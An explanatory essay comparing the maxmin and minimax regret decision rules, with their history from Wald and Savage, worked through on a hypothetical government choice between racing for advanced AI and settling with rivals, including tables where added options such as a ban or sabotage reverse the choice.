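# Minimax regret and maxmin utility in decisions about racing for advanced AI

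## The two rules and how they are computed

Maxmin and minimax regret are rules for choosing between actions when nobody can say how likely the possible outcomes are. Both come from mathematical statistics. Abraham Wald developed maxmin between 1939 and 1950, and Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions*. Planners have since used such rules for flood defences, waste management and electricity supply, where a project may have to last for decades.

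A government deciding how to develop advanced AI has a similar problem. It can race, developing the technology as fast as possible to be first. Or it can seek a settlement, an agreement with its rivals to slow or share development in return for a portion of the benefits. It can describe several ways either course might end and say roughly how good or bad each would be, but it lacks credible probabilities for them.

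Decision theorists call this condition deep uncertainty. The chooser can list the scenarios but has no credible or agreed probabilities for them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" as other names for it. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) uses the example of home heating in Britain. Homes may in future burn hydrogen, or they may mostly use electric heat pumps. The outcome depends on government action, technology and public attitudes, and Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to it.

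### The payoff table

The chooser starts with a table. Each row is an option, an action the chooser can take, and the full set of options is the menu. Each column is a scenario, a way the world may turn out that the chooser does not control (decision theorists call this a "state of nature"). The cell for option *a* and scenario *s* holds the payoff *u*(*a*, *s*), a number for how good the result would be.

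Drawing up the table requires strong assumptions. The chooser has to fix the columns in advance, so a scenario that nobody thought of has no effect on the decision under either rule. The choice must also not affect how likely each scenario is. Real decisions often fail this condition. Anderson and Zachary point out, before setting the difficulty aside, that a decision taken now can make the future that favours it more likely.

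Almost everyone in the field agrees on eliminating dominated options before applying either rule. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and strictly better in at least one. Usually more than one option remains, though, and according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019), there is no clearly best way to choose among them.

### The formulas

Maxmin compares options by their worst results. Find the lowest payoff in each row, then take the option for which that lowest payoff is highest:

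choose the *a* that maximises [ min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) ]

If the table lists costs instead of payoffs, the same rule is called minimax cost, and the chooser picks the option whose largest possible cost is smallest.

Minimax regret requires a second table. In each column, find the best payoff that any option on the menu achieves, and subtract each payoff in the column from it. The difference is the regret of option *a* in scenario *s*:

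*r*(*a*, *s*) = [ max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) ] − *u*(*a*, *s*)

Regret is zero for the best option in the column and can never be negative. Now find the largest regret in each row, and take the option for which it is smallest:

choose the *a* that minimises [ max over *s* of *r*(*a*, *s*) ]

The best payoff in a column depends on which options are included, so an option that nobody chooses can change the regret of the others.

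The word "regret" is slightly misleading, since the quantity is a calculated shortfall and not a feeling. Savage (1972) called it "loss" in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He found "regret" "charged with emotion" and worried that readers would think the chooser always learns the size of the shortfall afterwards. The name "regret" seems to go back to John Milnor in 1951, according to Orabona (2019) in *Online Learning*.

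Suppose there are two options, P and Q. In a normal year, P yields 100 and Q yields 10. In a disaster, P yields −1,000 and Q yields −999.

| Option | Payoff, normal year | Payoff, disaster | Worst payoff | Regret, normal year | Regret, disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 10 | −999 | −999 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Neither option dominates the other. Under maxmin the chooser takes Q because its worst payoff is one unit higher than P's, even though Q yields 90 units less in every normal year. Under minimax regret the chooser takes P because it falls short of the best available result by at most 1 unit, while Q can fall short by 90.

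Anderson and Zachary use a case of this shape to argue against minimax cost, because one terrible scenario settles the whole decision even though the choice makes almost no difference there. To check whether the problem extends beyond hand-picked cases, they took three options and two equally likely scenarios and drew all six costs at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3429 under minimax cost and 0.3286 under minimax regret. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and picked the option with the lowest average cost would average 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best possible result. The gap between the rules is modest, and the exercise scores them with equal probabilities, which a chooser under deep uncertainty cannot justifiably assume. Still, it suggests that the problem is not peculiar to P and Q.

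Minimax regret still takes a disaster into account when the choice makes a large enough difference to the outcome there. If P yielded −1,100 in the disaster instead of −1,000, its regret there would be 101, and both rules would select Q. The two rules can disagree more sharply when there are more options. In a four-option example in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the option that maxmin ranks first is ranked last by minimax regret.

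### Savage's objection to Wald

Wald considered a statistician who must act on incomplete data and has no prior probabilities for the possible states of the world. He treated the problem as a game against nature. He conceded that nature isn't trying to hurt the statistician, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it were, since nobody knows nature's choice. He offered little more argument than this for using maxmin in practice. As Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage*, Wald valued the rule largely for the theorems it helped him prove.

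Savage's 1951 review called Wald's version of the rule ultrapessimistic, because someone who chooses Q acts as though the disaster were certain. Savage objected more specifically that such a person may keep acting that way whatever the evidence shows. His later book illustrates this with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a payoff of −1 whether or not the ladder is sound. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10, for an injury, if it is not. Maxmin favors replacing the ladder, since −1 is better than −10. If these are the only two options, minimax regret also favors replacing it, because the largest regret is 2 for replacing it and 9 for using it.

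The two rules give different answers once the owner can test the ladder for nothing. Suppose the test passes every sound ladder and catches 95 defective ones in 100. An owner who follows the test can expect 1 if the ladder is sound and −1.45 if it is defective, the average of −1 and −10 in the proportions 95 to 5. Under maxmin the owner still throws the ladder away without regard to the test, because −1.45 is worse than −1, and the same holds for any test that ever passes a defective ladder. Under minimax regret the owner follows the test, because the largest regret from doing so is 0.45, compared with 2 for throwing the ladder away regardless. Savage thought it absurd that no observation, however relevant, could influence the owner's behaviour, and he concluded that Wald's form of the rule was untenable for statistics.

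That objection to maxmin was sound, but it can also apply to minimax regret. Giovanni Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that the regret rule has the same flaw, according to *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler 2015). Manski, who otherwise defends minimax regret, gives a concrete example. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that a doctor who follows minimax regret ignores the trial data entirely when patients differ along some continuous measure and nothing limits how a treatment's effect varies with it.

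It is unclear how far Savage and Wald disagreed. If the best achievable payoff is the same in every scenario, regret is that constant minus the payoff. The option whose largest regret is smallest then also has the highest minimum payoff, so the two rules coincide. Wald regarded such problems as typical. Savage thought the regret version was Wald's idea until Wald told him otherwise. The rules generally differ outside this special case, though *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people still confuse them.

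Savage also saw faults in his own rule. Like Wald, he let the chooser randomise. He imagined being offered an even-money bet in the early 1950s that the petrol engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking and refusing the bet each have a largest regret of one stake. Tossing a coin to decide lowers the expected regret to half a stake in both scenarios, so the rule recommends it. But a sensible person would have bet against obsolescence. Minimax regret ignores the odds even when the chooser has a rough idea of them. Savage found the rule acceptable, roughly, when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with what other serious options might lose. P, with a largest regret of 1, meets that condition, but the coin toss does not.

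### What the payoffs have to measure

For maxmin between plain options, a ranking of all the cells is enough. Minimax regret subtracts payoffs, so the sizes of the differences must be meaningful too. For example, the gap between 10 and 100 has to be ninety times as important as the gap between −1,000 and −999. Lowering P's disaster payoff from −1,000 to −1,100 kept the four payoffs in the same order, so it could not affect the choice under maxmin, but it reversed the choice under minimax regret. Maxmin also needs meaningful differences when the chooser averages over chances, as the ladder's owner did to get −1.45. Using both rules therefore requires a utility scale on which differences can be compared, and for a country that means putting lives, wealth and security into one number.

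Maxmin is sensitive in another way, because its choice can change when every payoff in one column rises by the same amount. Suppose that foreign aid adds 2,000 to both payoffs in the disaster. No regret changes, because the best payoff in that column rises by the same amount as the others. But the worst payoffs of P and Q are now 100 and 10, both in the normal year, so under maxmin the chooser switches from Q to P, even though the aid is the same under either option. Anderson and Zachary describe the same problem in energy planning, where the cost of building a national hydrogen network could determine a minimax-cost decision about how many power stations to build. Such background costs are often hard to estimate, and a planner who uses minimax regret doesn't need to know them.

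### What happens when probabilities return

If the chooser does have probabilities, regret adds nothing. Write *p*(*s*) for the probability of scenario *s* and *M*(*s*) for the best payoff available in it. The expected regret of option *a* is then

Σ *p*(*s*) *r*(*a*, *s*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *M*(*s*) − Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

The first sum on the right does not contain *a*, so it is the same for every option, and the option with the lowest expected regret is always the one with the highest expected utility. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster. The expected regret is *p* for P and 90(1 − *p*) for Q, so Q is the better choice only if *p* is above 90/91, or about 98.9 percent. Comparing expected payoffs gives the same threshold. Using regret can therefore change the choice only if the chooser ignores the probabilities and compares the largest regrets instead of the averages. The proof assumes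 that the choice does not affect the probabilities. If one option makes the disaster more likely, the first sum depends on *a*, and the equivalence can fail.

Maxmin is a limiting case of expected utility. Anderson and Zachary consider a chooser whose risk aversion grows without limit. In the limit, the scenario with the largest cost outweighs all the others, however small its probability, as long as that probability is not zero.

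A chooser who has some idea of the odds but cannot settle on one probability distribution can use maxmin expected utility. This rule finds each option's lowest expected utility across a set of candidate distributions and selects the option for which that figure is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized it in 1989. Minimax regret differs from regret theory, a psychological account of how people who expect to feel regret will give up some expected gain to avoid it. David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory in 1982.

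## A worked choice between racing and settling

Suppose a country has to choose between racing and settling, and can describe three ways events might go.

- Scenario A: A lead in AI is decisive, meaning that rivals can neither resist it nor catch up, and the rival would break a settlement. The country gains the lead if it races, and the rival gains it if the country settles.
- Scenario B: No lead is decisive, and the rival would keep a settlement. Racing brings an ordinary advantage at a high cost.
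- Scenario C: Racing ends in loss of control of AI. The rival would keep a settlement, and the settlement prevents the disaster.

The payoffs below are illustrations, not estimates. On this scale a decisive win is worth 100 and loss of control is worth 0.

| Option | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Payoff in C | Worst payoff | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
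| Race | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Settle | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Under maxmin the country settles, because the worst outcome of settling is 20 and the worst outcome of racing is 0. Under minimax regret it races, because racing can fall short of the best available result by at most 60, while settling can fall short by as much as 80.

The case for racing rests entirely on scenario A. Settling is better in B and C, so without A it would dominate racing and the country would need neither rule to choose. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace the case for racing to four assumptions: that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. All four hold in scenario A. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum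 doubt some of them, and whether real leads would be decisive is disputed.

### What the choice depends on

The maxmin choice here depends on only two cells, life under a dominant rival (20) and loss of control (0). The value of winning has no effect, so the country would still settle even if a decisive win were worth 1,000.

Minimax regret compares two differences. The country races when it would lose more by ceding the lead in A than by racing in C:

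*u*(race, A) − *u*(settle, A) > *u*(settle, C) − *u*(race, C)

Here that is 80 > 60. Moving the terms around gives

*u*(race, A) + *u*(race, C) > *u*(settle, A) + *u*(settle, C)

or 100 > 80. A country that thought A and C equally likely, and B impossible, would compare exactly these sums. So although the country never states a probability, with two options its choice under minimax regret is the same as if it had put even odds on the two scenarios with the largest regrets. If it did have odds for A and C, and still ignored B, it would settle once C had more than 80/140 of the probability, or about 57 percent.

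Scenario B does not affect the choice under either rule. The payoff from racing in B could be anything from 0 to 100 and both choices would stay the same, even if nearly everyone thought B the most likely of the three scenarios. Anderson and Zachary warn that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

### A settlement worth the same in every scenario

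The settlement in the table is fragile, since it is worth 60 if the rival keeps it and 20 if the rival breaks it. Suppose instead that the two countries could sign an agreement worth the same amount, *s*, in every scenario. They would probably have to sign it early, because a country that already knows it will win has much less reason to share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future.

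Let *D* be the payoff from a decisive win and *c* the payoff from catastrophe, with *s* and the other racing payoffs somewhere between them. Racing then has a largest regret of *s* − *c*, which occurs in the catastrophe. Settling has a largest regret of *D* − *s*, which occurs when the country could have won. Under minimax regret the country settles when

*D* − *s* < *s* − *c*, which means *s* > (*D* + *c*)/2

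The settlement has to be worth more than the midpoint between winning and catastrophe. Under maxmin the country settles whenever *s* > *c*.

With *D* = 100 and *c* = 0, a country using minimax regret holds out for more than 50, while a country using maxmin accepts 1. This is a serious weakness of maxmin in a negotiation, because a rival who knows the country uses it can offer almost nothing.

What the country has to receive in order to reach 50 depends on how it values resources. If utility is linear, 50 means half of everything the winner would have had. But the second half is probably worth less than the first. If utility is 100 times the square root of the country's share, a quarter of the resources already gives 100 × √0.25 = 50. The required share falls further if catastrophe is worse than getting nothing:

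| Utility of a share of the resources | Share needed if catastrophe is worth 0 | Share needed if catastrophe is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | more than 50% | more than 25% |
| 100 × square root of the share | more than 25% | more than 6.25% |

If catastrophe is worth −100, as bad as winning is good, the midpoint is 0 and any positive share is enough.

The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* applies diminishing utility to a world in which AI expands total resources a thousandfold. It uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources is worth the same. The essay argues that, for parties starting from today's resources, the difference between getting 50 percent and 90 percent of the new total is small compared with the gain from getting a substantial share at all.

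Suppose a decisive win would multiply a country's resources by 1,000, and catastrophe would only leave them at today's level. With logarithmic utility, the midpoint in utility between these outcomes is the square root of 1,000, or about 32 times today's resources, which is roughly 3 percent of what the winner would have. If catastrophe instead left the country with nothing, its utility would be negative infinity, and under minimax regret the country would accept any settlement that left it with something.

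These figures depend heavily on the choice of utility curve. The essay acknowledges that logarithmic utility describes people poorly, since most would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than one of $100 million. If anything, that lowers the share a country should need.

A more serious problem is that countries may want a decisive lead for reasons other than resources. A government may value power over others, or fear being in someone else's power, and a larger total does little to address either concern. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem. It also says that countries with unequal resources can still be secure against each other, but leaves the argument to further work. Without such security, a quarter of the resources could be worth much less than 50, because the country might not be able to keep it.

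### Changes that reverse the result

The result under minimax regret is easy to overturn. Each row below changes one thing in the original table.

| Change | Largest regret, racing | Largest regret, settling | Choice under minimax regret | Point at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | Race | |
| Loss of control is worth −50 instead of 0 | 110 | 80 | Settle | below −20 |
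| Settling pays 45 in A instead of 20 | 60 | 55 | Settle | above 40 |
| A new scenario in which racing starts a war (race −30, settle 60) | 90 | 80 | Settle | racing payoff below −20 |

Under maxmin the country settles in every row.

The original table puts domination by a rival at 20 and loss of control at 0, which makes them nearly equally bad. Many people would disagree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that outcomes such as human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival gaining a decisive advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the cost of losing control to exceed the value of a safe win. On the scale used here, that means a payoff below −100, well past the point where minimax regret switches from racing to settling. A government that defends racing by minimax regret therefore also has to defend a fairly mild estimate of how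 bad losing control would be.

The war scenario also has a basis in the literature. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states that believe AGI gives a decisive advantage have a reason to attack before a rival gets it, especially when the rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate them. They expect states in a race to consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centres. The payoff of 60 for settling is based on the assumption that an agreement removes the motive for war, which would be false if one side suspected the other of cheating.

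By adding this column, an analyst can reverse the decision without saying how likely war is. If the analyst leaves out C, racing's worst payoff is 50 and its largest regret is 10, so the country races under both rules.

Raising the payoff from settling in A means ensuring that a country that loses the race still does tolerably well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) discusses one way to do this, a treaty under which the winner shares the gains from AI with the loser. The transfer can be smaller than the table suggests, because sharing lowers the payoff from winning as well as raising the payoff from losing. If the winner in A hands over *t*, racing yields 100 − *t* and settling yields 20 + *t*. The regret of settling is then 80 − 2*t*, which drops below 60 once *t* is more than 10.

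But in scenario A, the rival breaks its promises. A rival with a decisive lead could refuse to pay, and nobody could force it to. The protection would have to work before the lead became decisive, for example through inspections that caught a violation early enough for the country to resume racing.

Settling also becomes harder to justify under an assumption in Tan's paper, which models two countries deciding when to deploy AGI. Tan assumes that if the system turns out to be misaligned, both countries suffer the same ruin, whichever of them deployed it. When each country compares deploying first with coming second, the cost of ruin is the same on both sides, so it cancels, however large it is.

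A loss that is the same under both options cancels out of regret here too. Suppose we add a scenario in which the rival races whatever the country does and then loses control of its AI, and racing and settling both have a payoff of −50. Neither option has any regret in that scenario, so the country still races under minimax regret. Under maxmin the two options are now tied, since both have a worst payoff of −50, and the country would choose whichever option made that disaster even slightly milder. Options P and Q illustrated the same weakness of maxmin.

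Under maxmin, the country races instead of settling if domination is worse than loss of control. With a payoff of −10 for settling in A, for example, it races under both rules. Someone could hold this view if they think permanent subjection to a totalitarian state would be worse than extinction.

### A planner who counts both countries

The table lists one country's payoffs. Suppose a planner cares equally about both countries and adds their payoffs together. Suppose also that in A the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, whichever country wins, and that in B and C both countries get the same payoff.

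| Option | Total in A | Total in B | Total in C | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 120 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Settle | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The planner has no regret from settling in A, because one country's loss is the other's gain. Settling is at least as good as racing in every scenario and better in B and C, so it dominates racing. Maxmin and minimax regret therefore no longer disagree, and the planner needs neither rule to choose. But two countries that each applied minimax regret to their own payoffs would both race.

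Tan derives a similar result with probabilities. For a planner who adds the two countries' payoffs, the division of the prize doesn't matter and the cost of ruin counts twice. Suppose that deployment costs 10, ruin would cost each country 100, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes the whole prize. According to Tan's formulas, a country in a race prefers to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 12.5. A planner would wait until it was worth 62.5, because the expected cost of ruin to both countries is 40 and (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5. If the country that came second received 40 percent of the prize, the threshold for a country in a race would also be 62.5.

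The planner's answer depends on being indifferent about who wins, and supporters of racing often are not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that a moral case for one country to race, as opposed to a self-interested one, must assume that its victory would be much better for the world. If the country's own victory is still worth 120 in total and the rival's victory is worth less, the regret of settling in A is the difference between them. That regret exceeds the 120 at stake in C only if the rival's victory is worth less than 0. The planner would have to consider a world run by the rival worse than one in which both countries had lost control of AI.

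### Blended options

A country might try to combine racing and settling, for example by accepting limits on part of its AI programme while pushing ahead with the rest. Let *z* be the share of racing, and suppose for now that payoffs change linearly with *z*. The payoff is then 20 + 80*z* in A, 60 − 10*z* in B and 60 − 60*z* in C.

Its regret is 80(1 − *z*) in A and 60*z* in C. More racing lowers the regret in A and raises it in C, so the largest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

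80(1 − *z*) = 60*z*, so *z* = 80/140, or about 57 percent

Maxmin balances the payoffs instead of the regrets:

20 + 80*z* = 60 − 60*z*, so *z* = 40/140, or about 29 percent

| Share of racing | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Payoff in C | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 29% | 43 | 57 | 43 | 43 | 57 |
| 57% | 66 | 54 | 26 | 26 | 34 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

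Blending helps under both rules and brings their recommendations closer together. Scenario B again does not affect the answer. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner chooses a single continuous quantity, as here, at most two scenarios determine the answer, provided the costs or regrets are reasonably well behaved.

The 57 percent comes from a general formula, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives for a health planner who can assign some patients to one treatment and the rest to another. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), minimax regret always leads to a mixture when there are two options and either might be better. The mixture's largest regret is the product of the two original regrets divided by their sum, here 80 × 60/140, or about 34.

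In the health planner's problem, maxmin never leads to a mixture. The planner knows only a range for each treatment, and both treatments might have their worst results at once, so mixing offers no protection. In the racing table, racing has its worst result in scenario C and settling in scenario A, so each option partly insures against the other. If we add a scenario in which racing has a utility of 0 and settling has a utility of 20, because the rival breaks the settlement and racing would have ended in loss of control anyway, the best blend under maxmin contains no racing, while the blend under minimax regret stays at 57 percent racing.

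Half-racing probably would not produce a proportional result. The formula suits medicine because, in the standard version of the problem, one patient's treatment does not affect anyone else. If half the patients get each treatment, the average result is halfway between the two. A country cannot be divided this way because it has one position relative to its rival and one exposure to catastrophe.

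A lottery would also make the payoffs proportional, but only on average. A government that drew lots with a 57 percent chance of racing would still end up either racing fully or settling fully, and its regret after the draw could be as large as 60 or 80. This is the same kind of recommendation as Savage's coin toss, and few governments could defend it in public.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of what half-racing might achieve. It models companies, not countries, during the period between AI automating machine-learning engineering and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. A company that puts half its computing power into capability research gets through this period in 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter lengthens this only to 22.1 months, because available computing power keeps growing, so a slower company has more of it for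 the later stages.

Four months can make a large difference because progress in the model accelerates sharply towards the end. Under Gan's equations, a company at half effort would be only about 44 percent of the way along the capability scale when a full-speed rival finished. If a lead of that size is decisive, the company at half effort in scenario A gets the loser's 20 rather than the proportional 60.

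Half the effort also yields less than half the safety. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed at 75 percent, as an input to the model and not an estimate. By the paper's figures, the first month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by only about 0.083, from a total of 1.39, and each later month lowers it by less. After four months of delay, the probability of catastrophe would still be at least 65 percent, assuming every company slows down. If only one makes the full delay, its rivals slow down only partway, and the benefit is smaller.

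Half-racing could also bring more than half the benefit of racing with full effort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage might require being very far ahead, so that no single step in capability would be enough. A country could then stay close enough behind its rival to deny it a decisive lead without racing at full speed. Every model of this kind makes an assumption about how much small leads matter. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the slightest advantage guarantees victory when the parties know what building superintelligence requires, and matters less as their uncertainty grows.

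Half-racing can be worth choosing even if its payoffs aren't proportional. To beat full racing under minimax regret, it only needs payoffs above 40 in A and above 0 in B and C, which keep its largest regret below 60. It beats settling under maxmin if its payoffs are above 20 in all three scenarios. A half-racer who loses the lead and gets 20 in A fails both tests. One who gets 50 in A and 10 in C passes the minimax regret test but fails the maxmin test.

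Roussel and colleagues think governments face a choice between pausing and racing. They suggest adding a middle option, in which a state continues development but pays more attention to safety, though they expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances. Manski considers planners who cannot split an allocation because laws or norms require equal treatment. Under minimax regret, such a planner chooses whichever option would have made up more than half of the ideal blend. For the country in the table, that option is racing, at 57 percent, and choosing it alone raises the country's largest regret from 34 to 60.

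## How an option nobody chooses can change the decision

A country that applies minimax regret to the original table races, because its largest regret is 60 if it races and 80 if it settles. Suppose the country could also choose an international ban on advanced AI. The ban is worth 0 in scenario A, where the rival breaks it and takes the decisive lead. It is worth 20 in B, where everyone gives up useful technology to prevent a disaster that would not have happened, and 90 in C, where it protects the country better than a settlement would.

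| Option | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Payoff in C | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Settle | 20 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Ban | 0 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

The country now settles, even though the payoffs from racing and settling have not changed. It does not choose the ban, which has the largest maximum regret of the three options. But the ban raises the best payoff in C from 60 to 90, which adds 30 to the regret of racing and settling there. Racing already had its largest regret in C, so its maximum regret rises to 90. Settling has its largest regret in A, so its maximum regret stays the same. If the ban's payoffs in A and B are held fixed, any payoff from the ban between 80 and 160 in C has this effect. Above 160, the country would choose the ban.

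An extra option can also push the country towards racing. Suppose that settling pays 45 in A instead of 20, so the country settles when racing is the only alternative. Now suppose the country can also sabotage the rival's AI programme. Sabotage is worth 120 in A, where it makes the country's lead more secure; 10 in B, where it starts a needless conflict; and −10 in C, where the country faces the conflict and also loses control of AI.

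| Option | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Payoff in C | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Settle | 45 | 60 | 60 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Sabotage | 120 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

The country now races, although it has learned nothing new about racing or settling. Under maxmin it settles in both examples, with or without the extra option, because settling never yields less than 20, while the worst payoff is 0 for racing, 0 for the ban and −10 for sabotage.

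### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice between two options not change when a third option, which the chooser does not take, is added or removed. Maxmin and expected utility satisfy this requirement because they score each option by its own payoffs, whereas an option's regret also depends on the other options available.

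The statistician Herman Chernoff, who had worked with Wald as a student, recalled that Savage at first persuaded him that minimax regret repaired Wald's rule. Chernoff then found an example in which minimax regret selected one option from the full menu but a different one after he removed a third. Kenneth Arrow had ruled out such switches in his work on collective choice. By Chernoff's account, Savage defended the rule for a while, then gave in and suggested that they look at Bruno de Finetti's work on personal probability. Chernoff published his objection in 1954.

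Savage set out the objection in his own book the same year and accepted it. He compared the rule's user to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. He wrote that it would be absurd to claim that such a rule selects the best option, but he knew of nobody who claimed this. He kept minimax regret as a rule of thumb for when the chooser has no workable idea of "best".

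Savage did not think the objection favoured maxmin. Maxmin ranks options consistently, but it violates what he called the sure-thing principle, under which scenarios where two options have the same utility should not affect the choice between them. For example, adding the earlier scenario in which the rival loses control of its AI whatever the country does turned a maxmin preference for settling into a tie. According to Savage, someone who wants both a consistent ranking and the sure-thing principle has in practice adopted probabilities.

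He also described a case where the switch seems natural. In his version of the rule for groups, the columns stand for different members' opinions instead of scenarios. A banquet committee might be about to agree on chicken, hear that goose is available, and compromise on duck. A cabinet could do the same if one minister believed in A, another in B and a third in C. If a ban were then offered, the minister who believed in C would consider racing 90 worse than the best option, up from 60, and would probably resist it harder.

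Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules of this kind through the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a modern version of the comparison. Maxmin and minimax regret both rank all the options on a given menu, and both rank one option above another if it is better in every scenario. Their rankings don't depend on how the scenarios are named, and don't change if an analyst splits one scenario into two with identical payoffs.

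Maxmin satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, while minimax regret satisfies only a weaker form of it. Only minimax regret satisfies a second requirement, that a risk the chooser cannot avoid should not affect the choice. Suppose there is an even chance that events take the original decision out of the country's hands, leaving it with 0 in A, 0 in B and 100 in C. Racing is then worth 50, 25 and 50 on average, and settling is worth 10, 30 and 80. Under maxmin the country switches from settling to racing, because racing's lowest average is 25 and settling's is 10. Every regret halves, so under minimax regret the country still races.

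Puppe and Schlag prove that, given the shared axioms and some overlap between the payoffs possible in different scenarios, each rule is the only one that meets its own set of requirements. So no rule can meet all of minimax regret's requirements and also satisfy full independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Treating all the scenarios as equally likely satisfies both of the disputed requirements, but the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. In the original table, racing averages 50 and settling about 47. If the analyst splits C into two kinds of accident with the same payoffs, racing averages 37.5 and settling 50. Chernoff found that after he dropped one requirement from his own list, only equal probabilities satisfied the rest. He took this to mean that there could be no objective way of doing science, and held the results back for several years, hoping someone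 would resolve the problem.

### How far the problem extends

Anderson and Zachary prove that the fault doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. If an option is strictly the best on the menu in even one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax regret choice. The new option has to be far better than everything else in that scenario and very bad in the others. Every old option then has its largest regret in that scenario, and the one that was already best there has the smallest. The new option isn't chosen because its bad results in the other scenarios give it a larger maximum regret. The ban and the sabotage option work in a similar way but need smaller margins.

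This matters when the people who propose options have a stake in the result. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can fund any combination of projects X, Y and Z. With all three available, minimax regret leads the planner to fund only Y. If Z drops out, the planner funds X and Y. Z gets no money either way, but the firm behind X loses its contract if a competitor submits Z. Costs in the example are additive, so the switch does not depend on any interaction between the projects.

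Removing options that nobody would choose can also change the decision. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, calls this a "dubious property" of the rule and traces it to the loss of an option that was best in at least one scenario. The country that could blend racing and settling chose 57 percent racing. Suppose a chip shortage rules out any share above 80 percent. The most the country could get in A is now 84 instead of 100, so its regret is 80(0.8 − *z*) in A and still 60*z* in C. These are equal at about 46 percent, so the country now chooses that share, even though it has lost only options it was not going to use.

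Another rule based on regret would not solve the problem. Anderson and Zachary consider every rule that combines an option's regrets into a single score that changes continuously and never improves when a regret grows. If such a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives on menus of three or more options, it must amount to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

Their proof starts from the fact that changing a third option can raise or lower the regrets of the other two by the same amount in one scenario, as the ban added 30 to both in C. Independence requires that the order of the two stay the same after any such shift, so it can depend only on the difference between their regrets in each scenario. With continuity, this means the score must be a weighted sum of the regrets, with fixed, non-negative weights. Scaled to add up to one, the weights work as probabilities,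 and minimising expected regret is the same as minimising expected cost. A country that wants to use regret and also ignore the ban would therefore need probabilities, which it said it did not have.

With only two options, the minimax regret choice is always the best on average under some set of probabilities, as it was under even odds on A and C in the original table. With three options, there may be no such probabilities. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, the first option costs 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios, the second costs 0, 5 and 2, and the third costs 5, 0 and 0. Each scenario has an option that costs 0, so the costs are also the regrets. If the planner cannot choose by tossing a coin, the minimax regret choice is the first option, because its largest regret is 4 and the others have 5. But no probabilities would make it the cheapest on average, because a coin toss between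 the other two has expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower in every scenario.

Comparing options two at a time can also produce a cycle. Anderson and Zachary construct three options such that a planner who uses minimax regret prefers *y* to *x*, *z* to *y*, and *x* to *z*. The three options in the sabotage table form a cycle too:

| Pair on the menu | Largest regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|
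| Race or settle | 60 and 55 | Settle |
| Race or sabotage | 20 and 40 | Race |
| Settle or sabotage | 75 and 70 | Sabotage |

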